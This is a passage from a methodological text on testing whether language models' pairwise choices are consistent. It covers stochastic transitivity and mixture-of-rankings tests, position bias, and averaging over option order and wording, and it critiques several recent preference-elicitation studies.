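The table also treats refusals as equally likely on every pair, but in the task experiment they were not. If a model refuses mainly when both options are harmful, dropping its refusals removes most of the evidence about the bottom of its ranking. Counting them as indifference would record two harmful tasks as equally good, when the model may only have been unwilling to do either. Including "do nothing" among the options, as in the task experiment, lets the model rank both tasks below doing nothing without ranking them against each other. A statement such as "I have no preference between these" is much better evidence of indifference than a refusal, and an experimenter should count the two separately.

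## Testing whether choice probabilities fit one ranking, several rankings or none

When choices are recorded as probabilities, a test of consistency has to allow for variation. The model in the three-option example picks y over x 30 percent of the time without contradicting its ranking. The probabilities a consistent chooser could produce depend on why its choices vary. It may have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes, or it may have several rankings and follow different ones on different occasions without making mistakes. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) trace the standard test of each explanation to a 1960 paper by H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak.

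### One ranking and some mistakes

The least demanding test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that some ranking agree with the majority choice on every pair. If x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x must be chosen over z at least half the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky used this test in a 1969 experiment in which people chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person picked it more than half the time.

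Strong stochastic transitivity also considers the size of each majority. The probability of choosing x over z must be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities, x over y and y over z. The example passes because the first probability is 0.845 and the other two are both 0.70. Any options that sit on one scale with the same noise also pass, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate version, in which the probability of choosing x over z must be higher than the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal.

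A model can pass all of these tests with probabilities close to one half. Wasson and colleagues, who apply several of the tests in this section to moral choices, therefore add a high-certainty test. There must be a single ranking such that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.9. Song and colleagues use the same threshold but write the test as a conditional. If the model chooses x over y and y over z, each with a probability of at least 0.9, it must also choose x over z with at least that probability. A model that chose at random would pass this test as written, because none of its choices would reach 0.9. Almost none of their models passed, so in practice they must have required every pair to reach the threshold.

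### Several rankings and no mistakes

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a student who lets an adviser choose where they meet. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, so the majority choices form a cycle. But the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer meeting place. Each day's choices follow a ranking by distance, and the cycle appears only when the three days are combined.

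The mixture test checks whether some mixture of rankings could produce the observed probabilities. Take any ranking of three options and count how many of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x" are true in it. The count can't be three, because that would be a cycle, or zero, because that would be the reverse cycle. Averaged over any mixture of rankings, the three probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Since p(zx) equals 1 − p(xz), the upper limit gives the triangle inequality:

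p(xy) + p(yz) − p(xz) ≤ 1

The lower limit gives the same inequality with the options in reverse order. Regenwetter and colleagues add a second adviser, who picks the first place over the second 90 percent of the time, the second over the third 90 percent, and the first over the third 70 percent. The majority choices fit a single ranking, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because the adviser would then have to pick the first place over the third at least 80 percent of the time.

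With up to five options, checking the inequality for every set of three is enough. With six or more, further conditions must also hold. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a computer search for weights on them that would reproduce the 21 choice probabilities. Fifty options have about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> rankings, far too many to list.

### Where the tests disagree

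The table applies the tests to seven sets of probabilities.

| p(xy), p(yz), p(xz) | Weak | Strong | High certainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.845 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
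| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Wasson and colleagues use the second and third rows to show that a model can pass either the weak test or the mixture test while failing the other. The second row fails the mixture test because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z. That would make x always beat z, but in this row x and z tie. The third row fails the weak test because its majorities form a cycle, but a model could produce them by using the ranking xyz 40 percent of the time and the rankings yzx, zxy and zyx 20 percent of the time each. The second row is only a borderline pass on the weak test, because the tie also means that z beats x at least half the time. Since x beats y, the weak rule would then require z to beat y at least half the time, and it never does. Raising the probability that x beats z from 0.5 to 0.51 avoids this problem, and the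 row still fails the mixture test.

Changing the temperature does not affect the results for weak and strong transitivity, because it preserves the signs and relative sizes of the logit gaps. A higher temperature does make the high-certainty test harder to pass and the mixture test easier. If the fourth row describes a model at temperature 1, its probabilities at temperature 2 are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60, which pass the mixture test. Even the cycle in the last row passes at temperature 4, where each step has a probability of about 0.63. Passing the mixture test is therefore poor evidence of preferences when the probabilities are close to one half.

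For studies of people, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, recommends abandoning weak transitivity in favour of the mixture test. One reason is that if a person picks x over y nearly half the time, explaining this with a single ranking means assuming that nearly half of those choices are mistakes. This objection is weaker for a language model that answers with its first token, because the noise is the random draw from the model's probabilities. Weak and strong transitivity are natural tests for such a model under a fixed prompt. The mixture test makes more sense when something that could change the ranking, such as the reasoning trace or the prompt, varies between runs.

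### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested six Llama 2 and four Llama 3 models. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half had further training to chat or follow instructions. The models chose between two gambles at a time, both from the same set of five. Three of the five sets came from Tversky's experiment. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 one-token answers. They combined the two orders, which gave 20 answers per pair from each model in each format.

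For each model, gamble set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors. One measured how much better the data fit weak transitivity than a model that allows any probabilities, and the other did the same for the mixture of rankings. They treated a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Eleven of the 600 factors fell below 0.316, ten for the mixture and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-trained models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture was the best-supported description in most cases. The researchers conclude that the models generally satisfied transitivity.

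The support for the mixture may mean very little. With five options, only 5 percent of all possible sets of probabilities satisfy the mixture test and 12 percent satisfy weak transitivity. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor can't exceed about 20 for the mixture or about 8 for weak transitivity. If the 20 answers split evenly on every pair, the factor for the mixture would be close to its maximum, because all the probabilities are probably near one half, where the triangle inequality holds easily. The factor for weak transitivity would be exactly 1. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would produce this even split, because the researchers combined the answers from both orders of each pair. Its answers would therefore count as strong evidence for a mixture of rankings.

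The usual statistical method treats answers to different pairs as independent, which cuts the number of unknowns for five gambles from 1,023 to 10. Researchers who study people put filler questions between the gambles to make this assumption reasonable. Song and colleagues gave the model no memory of earlier questions, but they reset the random seed before each one. Within a seed, the same pseudo-random numbers probably decided the answers to every pair, so those answers may not be independent. Their list also contains one seed twice, so there were only nine different seeds.

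The 2026 study by Song and colleagues avoided both sampling problems by reading token probabilities. They tested 20 open-weight models on the five gamble sets in six formats, so each model had 30 chances to pass each test. On average, models passed the mixture test 25.2 times at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 times at temperature 2. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to choice probabilities moving closer to 50%. Base models passed the mixture test more often than instruction-trained models (28.5 versus 24.9 times) but passed weak transitivity less often (19.9 versus 24.4). Only two models, both instruction-trained versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, passed the high-certainty test, and neither did so more than five times. Most of the models therefore had weak preferences at best between these gambles, at least when their probabilities were averaged over the two orders.

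At temperature 1, Song and colleagues found 330 sets of three gambles whose majority choices formed a cycle, and 222 of these cycles ran in the direction Tversky had predicted for people. The models preferred the higher prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance when they were further apart. A rule like this compares the gambles one attribute at a time and can produce choices that cycle, and so fit no ranking, even without noise or a change of ranking.

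Song and colleagues also showed twelve of the models their ten most recent choices before each new question. This lowered the average number of passes from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the mixture test. The result also depended heavily on question order. Across ten random orders, the number of times Llama 2 13B passed the mixture test ranged from 0 to 30. Earlier answers in the context can therefore make a model's choices either more consistent or much less so.

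### The evidence for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models have several rankings, and that experimenters mistake the resulting variation in choices for noise around a single ranking. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The car task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on how self-driving cars should behave. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each combination repeatedly.

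Chawla and colleagues first tested strong transitivity. They sorted the items by how often each won overall. Then, for every three items x, y and z in that order, they measured how far p(xz), the probability that x is chosen over z, fell short of the larger of p(xy) and p(yz). To estimate the average shortfall that sampling noise alone would produce, they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of winning depended only on the difference between two items' overall win rates.

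The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases with the wordings and orders pooled, and it was larger in all 28 combinations of model and task with each wording and order analysed separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 (0.02 percentage points) for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 (9.2 percentage points) for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With this much data, even a negligible departure from strong transitivity can be statistically significant.

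They then fitted a model with up to five scales of value. For each answer, the language model is assumed to pick scale k with probability π<sub>k</sub> and then choose according to that scale:

P(x over y) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> [ α<sub>k</sub> / 2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) q<sub>k</sub> ]

Here q<sub>k</sub> is the softmax choice probability on scale k, and α<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the choice is made by coin flip, as in their treatment of refusals. This is called a mixture Bradley-Terry model because the Bradley-Terry model is the softmax rule for pairs. Each scale ranks every option, but choices from it are still noisy.

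Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π<sub>k</sub> log π<sub>k</sub>). Two equally common rankings give 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.38. They also fitted the model to human participants' answers in the Moral Machine and found weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, an effective number of about 2.57. The largest group of human answers protected children and pregnant women, and the second largest protected people of high status. The table shows the results for the language models, with an asterisk where the fit did not converge properly.

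| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The numbers near 5 warrant particular caution because five is the most the method allows, and because in tests on simulated data the method recovered the true scales less accurately when there were five.

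Finally, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

### What a failure of strong transitivity rules out

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain their data. The first claim is true under their definition, in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Economists usually define random utility models more broadly, with no restriction on the noise. Under the broader definition, the choice probabilities are guaranteed only to pass the mixture test, and the mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is a random utility model.

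The difference matters because they name *Utility Engineering* as an example of the approach they reject. In that paper, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own standard deviation, so the noise is not identically distributed across outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have mean values of 1, 0 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Then x beats y with a probability of about 1.00, y beats z with a probability of 0.51, and x beats z with a probability of 0.59. Strong transitivity would require the last probability to be about 1.00. The three options can still be ranked by mean value, but z's value varies so much that z often beats each of the others.

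The Thurstonian model does imply moderate transitivity. The probability of choosing one option over another rises with the gap between their means divided by their combined spread, which is √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>z</sub>²) for x and z. The gap from x to z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, and the combined spread for x and z is no more than the sum of the combined spreads for those two pairs. The ratio for x and z therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios. Refuting the model in *Utility Engineering* would require more violations of moderate or weak transitivity than sampling noise produces.

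Chawla and colleagues show one violation of weak transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items make 19,600 sets of three, and they do not report weak transitivity separately for each wording and order.

Those separate analyses also leave position bias in the data. In each one, the item with the lower number in the researchers' list is either always first or always second. Suppose the values of x, y and z, in logits, are 0.7, 1.2 and 0, and being listed first adds 1 to an item's value. If z always comes before x and x before y, then x beats y with probability 0.62, y beats z with probability 0.55, and z beats x with probability 0.57. These choices form a cycle because of position bias, even though the items have a single scale of values. Pooling the two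 orders equally would cancel a constant position bias, but Chawla and colleagues' pooled analysis also combines the four wordings, which could each have a different scale.

The option letters could have a similar effect. According to their published procedure, Chawla and colleagues drew two random letters for each pair and kept them for all its wordings and orders. If a model picks some letters more often than others, many pairs will have their own bias that persists across wordings and orders, which the simulated datasets do not contain. The researchers note that they could repeat the test with fixed letters, but they focused on wording and order. Their test therefore does not rule out that one scale plus ordinary answer biases could explain the choices.

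### Whether the fitted rankings exist

The prediction results are better evidence for several rankings, because a random letter bias in one pair would not help predict a different pair. The strength of this evidence depends on the alternatives tested, and Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with coin flips and with single scales that have the same noise for every item. They did not try a Thurstonian model with a separate standard deviation for each item or a model that compares options on several attributes. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

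One of the paper's examples might fit a single scale with unequal noise. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, Denver ranks third on two of the fitted scales, which have a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st on the scale with the most weight. Denver is actually the nineteenth-largest US city. The model could have several rankings of cities, or it could have one ranking and a very unreliable estimate for Denver. Comparing the mixture with a Thurstonian model on the hidden pairs would help show which description fits better.

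The different measures also don't agree well with one another. Strong transitivity fails in all eight of the table's 28 combinations where the effective number of rankings is 1.00. OLMo 3 on half-lives has one of the five largest violations but only one fitted ranking, so something other than multiple rankings must have caused that violation, possibly position or letter bias. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains in prediction for jokes and cities to the models having nearly one ranking on those tasks. But in their own results, five of the seven models have at least 1.6 effective rankings on jokes and four have more than 2 on cities, so prediction can evidently improve little even when several rankings are fitted.

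Even a perfect prediction would not settle the question, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. The example model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845 came from one logit scale, but the two mixtures in the table also produce them, up to rounding.

| Ranking | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| xyz | 43.4% | 55.5% |
| xzy | 18.6% | 14.5% |
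| yxz | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| yzx | 4.1% | 0% |
| zxy | 8.0% | 0% |
| zyx | 3.4% | 15.5% |

Answers from separate sessions reveal only the choice probabilities, so even an unlimited number could not show whether the model has one noisy scale, six rankings or four. Chawla and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean only that the models behave as if they had such rankings. This claims less than their suggestion that language models "may not in fact be singular but plural".

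Qwen 2.5 14B writes no reasoning trace, so with a fixed prompt it has no step before sampling the label, apart from a few formatting tokens, that could randomly select a ranking. The model's 4.48 effective rankings of half-lives might reflect differences between the wordings and orders that Chawla and colleagues pooled, or they might only be a convenient description of its probabilities. Fitting a separate scale to each wording and order would test the first explanation.

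A model that reasons could pick a ranking in a more literal sense. In a dilemma about a runaway car, it might focus on protecting children in one trace and on who was obeying the traffic signal in another, and choose accordingly. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the fitted rankings in reasoning traces or in the network's internal activity. An experimenter could sort the traces by their main consideration and check whether each group's choices on new pairs match a different fitted ranking. A match would be evidence that the rankings are part of how the model chooses, but not that each ranking belongs to a separate agent.

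## Averaging over option order and wording

Many of the choice probabilities in the previous section were averages over several prompts. Language models tend to favor options in certain positions, so experimenters usually ask each question twice, with the options swapped, and average the results. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, adjusts token probabilities before fitting a scale, because the probability that x beats y in one order and the probability that y beats x in the other often don't add up to one.

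The average is a sensible estimate of what a model would choose if users listed the options in random order. But it can make very different models look alike, and it can make a model look either more or less consistent when tested.

### What the average hides

The table shows how often four imaginary models choose x over y.

| Model | x listed first | x listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
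| Always picks the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers x, with no position bias | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prefers x equally, but being first adds 3 logits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The first two models have the same average. But an online shop could make the first model buy any product by listing it first, while the coin-tosser would buy that product half the time. Real models vary widely in how often order decides their choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts, one of them written by a language model. Depending on the run, the order decided the choice for between 8 and 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent.

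The last two models value x and y identically, but the average makes the biased one look almost indifferent. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this effect for close comparisons. Let D be the probability of choosing the option listed first minus the probability of choosing the one listed second, when the two are equally good. Averaging the probabilities over both orders multiplies the logit gap by about 1 − D². A model that picks the first of two equal options 90 percent of the time has a D of 0.8, so its averaged choices show only about 36 percent of the true gap.

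An experimenter who can read logits can avoid the shrinkage by averaging the logit gaps instead of the probabilities. In the last row, x leads by 3.847 logits when it comes first and trails by 2.153 when it comes second. The average is a lead of 0.847, which corresponds to the original 0.70. This works only if the position bias favors the first option by the same number of logits in both orders. It also doesn't work with small tallies, because 20 identical answers don't give a finite logit gap.

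### "Always pick A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that if a model picks A in both orders, 0.5 is the right estimate of how often it prefers either option. They propose that some models have learned to answer with the same letter whenever they have no preference. If so, averaging over both orders correctly shows that the model is indifferent.

They offer three pieces of evidence. When neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B, whatever the question. GPT-4o also answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car. Finally, averaging the data over both orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models.

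An ordinary position bias would produce all three results. It would push every close comparison towards the same letter and have no visible effect on lopsided ones. Averaging would also improve the predictions, because answers from a single order reflect both an option's value and the advantage of its position. The evidence doesn't show that a model is indifferent whenever order determines its answer, but it does show the more important point, that a model can have strong order effects and still have preferences.

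Testing more dollar amounts would help distinguish indifference from position bias. Suppose GPT-4o answered A, the first option listed, in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000. If that meant indifference, GPT-4o would be indifferent between the car and $2,000 and between the car and $8,000, although it surely prefers $8,000 to $2,000. A position bias explains the same answers without this contradiction. If utility is logarithmic in money, the car is worth about $4,000, and listing an option first has the same effect as doubling its dollar value.

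In online discussion of the paper, critics also objected that the order of the options affects some answers more than their content does, so the preferences may be weak and the experiment may not measure what it is meant to. Another reader replied that order is one more source of variation, which the Thurstonian model already allows for. But the noise in that model is random and independent for each outcome, whereas a position effect is predictable from the prompt. One critic suggested treating the favored position as part of the outcome and estimating its worth in money or lives, as in the car example, but also found the indifference explanation plausible.

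A more direct test is to let the model answer that the options are equal, as Mahajan and colleagues did. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared forced choices with choices that included an "Equal" option. Four models judged pairs of summaries of 200 news articles, in both orders and with the article before or after the summaries. In forced choices, the models picked the same position in both orders for 24 to 53 percent of pairs.

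If these answers expressed indifference, the models should have switched to "Equal" when it was offered. Picking the same position twice became less common in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. But the models often answered "Equal" in only one order, so the total share of pairs with conflicting answers rose in six of the eight. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 used "Equal" for one pair out of 1,200, and its share of conflicting answers rose from 53 to 70 percent.

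The results fit the indifference explanation better when the models judged one criterion at a time, such as fluency, and wrote an analysis of the summaries first. With both the analysis and the "Equal" option, the models gave 44 to 65 percent fewer conflicting answers than with neither, and they answered "Equal" in both orders for more than half the pairs. Some position effects therefore probably reflect indifference, but the DeepSeek result shows that an experimenter can't assume this for every model. Also, the models were judging quality, which may differ from stating a preference between states of the world.

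Zarei and colleagues also checked whether order mattered more when the summaries were more alike. The average similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.876 for pairs with conflicting answers and 0.868 for the others. This is weak evidence against the indifference explanation, because all the summaries covered the same article at about the same length, and textual similarity is not the same as equal quality.

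### Estimating the position bias

Instead of averaging the bias away, an experimenter can estimate it together with the utilities:

P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u<sub>first</sub> − u<sub>second</sub> + b)))

Here u<sub>first</sub> and u<sub>second</sub> are the utilities of the two options and b is the advantage of being listed first. Liu and colleagues trace this kind of term to statistical work from the 1970s. They estimated a separate b for each language model that judged other models' answers. One judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retrained by DeepSeek, chose the first answer in more than 99 percent of comparisons that appeared in both orders.

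With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, averaging over both orders gave only 54 percent of the sensitivity to quality that the method with a position term did. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons, adding a position term moved GPT-4 above an early Claude model, which matched the ranking from human votes. Changes this large require a strong bias. By the 1 − D² rule, a bias of 0.2 logits shrinks close gaps by about 1 percent, and a bias of 3 logits shrinks them by about 82 percent. This fits with *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which randomized the order, found a small bias, and calculated that it had a negligible effect on the fitted scores.

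Using a single value of b assumes the bias is the same in every prompt, which is often false. In the summary study, DeepSeek V3.1 favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, might strengthen a bias towards items that come earlier in the alphabet. An experimenter should therefore estimate b separately for each wording and layout.

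Even a constant b matters mostly when the options have similar utilities, as Buchanan and Foster found in the portfolio experiment.

### Averaging over wordings

Different wordings are frames for the same choice only if they express the same question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their prompts into six other languages, changed the punctuation, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes. This suggests that the broad ordering is stable, but not that close comparisons are. The correlation would also not reveal effects of option order if each set of utilities had already been averaged over both orders, as in the main experiment.

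One of the online critics tried a larger change. In the original prompts, each option was that some number of people from a particular group would be saved from a terminal illness. The critic added that the people in the other option would die. With this addition, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. One of the paper's authors replied that the new wording implies different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. If so, the two versions describe different options, and an average over them would not measure the model's preference in either version.

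### How pooling changes a consistency test

Even when every frame asks the same question, pooling can create or destroy consistency. Each set of three numbers in the table gives p(xy), p(yz) and p(xz). The third example comes from Wasson and colleagues.

| Separate frames | Majority choices in each frame | Pooled probabilities | Pooled majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) | Two opposite cycles | (0.6, 0.6, 0.55) | Ranking xyz |
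| (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | Rankings xyz, yzx and zxy | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | Cycle |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0) | Rankings xyz and yzx | (0.55, 0.75, 0.45) | Cycle |

In the first example, the model's preferences cycle in one direction under one wording and in the opposite direction under the other. The cycles partly cancel, and the pooled majorities follow a ranking that the model didn't use under either wording. The second example is Condorcet's voting paradox, with prompts in place of voters. Each of the three frames has a perfect ranking, but two frames put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x.

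Pooling affects the mixture test differently. If every frame passes the test, the pooled data must pass, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. But the pooled data can also pass when every frame fails, because averaging tends to move probabilities towards one half, where the test is easy to pass. In the first example, p(xy) + p(yz) − p(xz) equals 1.6 in one frame and −0.3 in the other, both outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, while the pooled value is 0.65.

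Sometimes the consistency that pooling creates reflects the model's values. In the previous section, position bias made a model with one scale of values produce a cycle, and averaging over both orders recovers that model's ranking. The logits help distinguish this case from the first example in the table. If position adds a constant bias, swapping the options shifts the logit gap by the same amount in every pair, always in favor of the option that moves to first place. If the shifts vary a lot between pairs, position is doing more than adding a constant bias, and the pooled ranking may not describe any stable values.

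### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues show how much pooling can matter. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory of the values behind moral judgments: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each, they took six one-sentence descriptions of a violation from an existing collection. One violation of physical care is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and one violation of loyalty is the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

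The researchers sorted the violations into six blocks, from most to least severe according to human ratings. Each block contained one violation of each principle, giving 21 pairs. The researchers asked five models which violation in each pair was morally worse, presenting each pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one for each combination of model, block and order. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test, and how many of its six blocks gave the same result in both orders.

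| Model | Weak transitivity | High certainty | Mixture | Blocks unaffected by order | Weak and mixture tests after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Pass both |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Pass both |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Pass both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass both |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fail both |
| Total | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 30 | 4 of 5 models |

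In 26 of the 30 blocks, reversing the order changed the ranking or which violations of transitivity occurred. Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. After averaging, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, but none passed the high-certainty test. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although it had failed on each of the 12 sets. The researchers conclude that the apparent moral hierarchy is an artifact of averaging.

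The separate results show more structure than that conclusion suggests. Only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven options fit a ranking, so models that chose at random would almost never pass the weak test. GPT-5.2 also failed the mixture test in some sets where it passed the high-certainty test, perhaps for the same reason that the earlier example with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.9 did.

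On the other hand, a model can pass the weak test within one order because of position bias. Suppose the seven violations always appear in the same sequence, so that the first is listed before the other six in its pairs, the second before the remaining five, and so on. A model that always answers "1" then produces a perfect ranking with complete certainty. If the order within each pair is reversed, the model produces the reverse ranking. It passes all three tests in both orders.

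Several results resemble this pattern. Llama 4 passed the weak test in both orders of the fifth block, but its two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. Gemini's rankings of the same block also disagreed on 20 pairs, and Grok's rankings of the fourth block disagreed on 18. In each of those pairs, the model chose the same option number in both orders, not the same violation. Experiments therefore have to compare frames as well as test for transitivity within each one.

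The pooled rankings are not entirely artificial. Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate results, but GPT-5.2's is identical to its ranking of the fourth block in both orders. Pooling may also have recovered a real tendency to judge more severe violations as worse, which a strong sensitivity to order had obscured in some models. Averaged over the six blocks, the human ratings put the principles in this order: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same pooled ranking, which differs from the human order only in that liberty and emotional care trade places.

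The researchers pooled over order and blocks at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the change came from averaging over order. Changing the order only presents the same choice differently, while each block contains different violations. A person could reasonably rank cruelty to cats above an insult to one's country and still rank a minor act of cruelty below a serious betrayal. Disagreement between blocks is therefore much less of a problem than disagreement between orders. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets, so others could pool each block over order alone and repeat the tests.

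### Several rankings or several frames

The moral choices also bear on Chawla and colleagues' claim that language models have several latent rankings. The softmax noise and coin flips in their formula are both compatible with the mixture test, so a model that fits the formula should pass the test in every frame. But 47 of the 60 separate sets of moral choices failed. A mixture of rankings usually did not exactly describe the choices within one frame, though some of the failures may be tiny, and the two studies used different models and questions.

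The pooled data usually did fit a mixture of rankings. This would happen if a model followed one ranking when the options were shown in one order and another when the order was reversed, because averaging would mix the two. The experimenter's choice of prompt would then determine the ranking, rather than a random selection by the model. Some of the latent rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted could have the same origin.

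Economists developed theories of choices like these in the late 2000s. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein described choice as depending on both a set of options and a frame, and Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a similar approach to judging what is good for people whose choices depend on irrelevant details. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. For pairs of options, this means keeping only the preferences that hold in every frame. If the choices in each frame follow a ranking, these preferences cannot form a cycle.

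This rule keeps all 21 of GPT-5.2's preferences when applied to the two orders of the fourth moral block. It keeps only three of Grok's: physical care above sanctity, and authority and emotional care each above loyalty. The other 18 pairs stay unranked, which is different from recording indifference. The rule can leave very few preferences, and adding more frames can remove preferences but not add them. But it prevents the experimenter from attributing to the model any ranking that a change of order would reverse.

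### Testing before pooling

An experimenter should first test each frame separately, using the same set of questions in each. Where possible, they should randomize the order of options within each pair, so that a model that always picks the first option doesn't pass by producing a ranking of the list. They should then swap the options in every pair for the reversed prompts.

The next step is to report how much the choices differ between frames. For option order, a report can give both probabilities for each pair, or at least the share of pairs in which the same option won in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, reports order-sensitive pairs separately because "a symmetric average would erase that information". It also counts the two orders of a pair as one observation, since treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

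As with ties and refusals, an experimenter who drops order-sensitive pairs should report how much data they excluded. In the summary study, at most 1.7 percent of the sets of three summaries with stable winners in all three pairs contained a cycle. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets, depending on the model and layout, met that condition.

Researchers should pool results across orders and wordings last, with weights that match the purpose. Equal weights on both orders suit a product that shuffles its options. If a product always lists the cheapest option first, the probabilities from that order predict the model's choices in that product better than any average of the two orders.

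## Changing the persona or the task around the question

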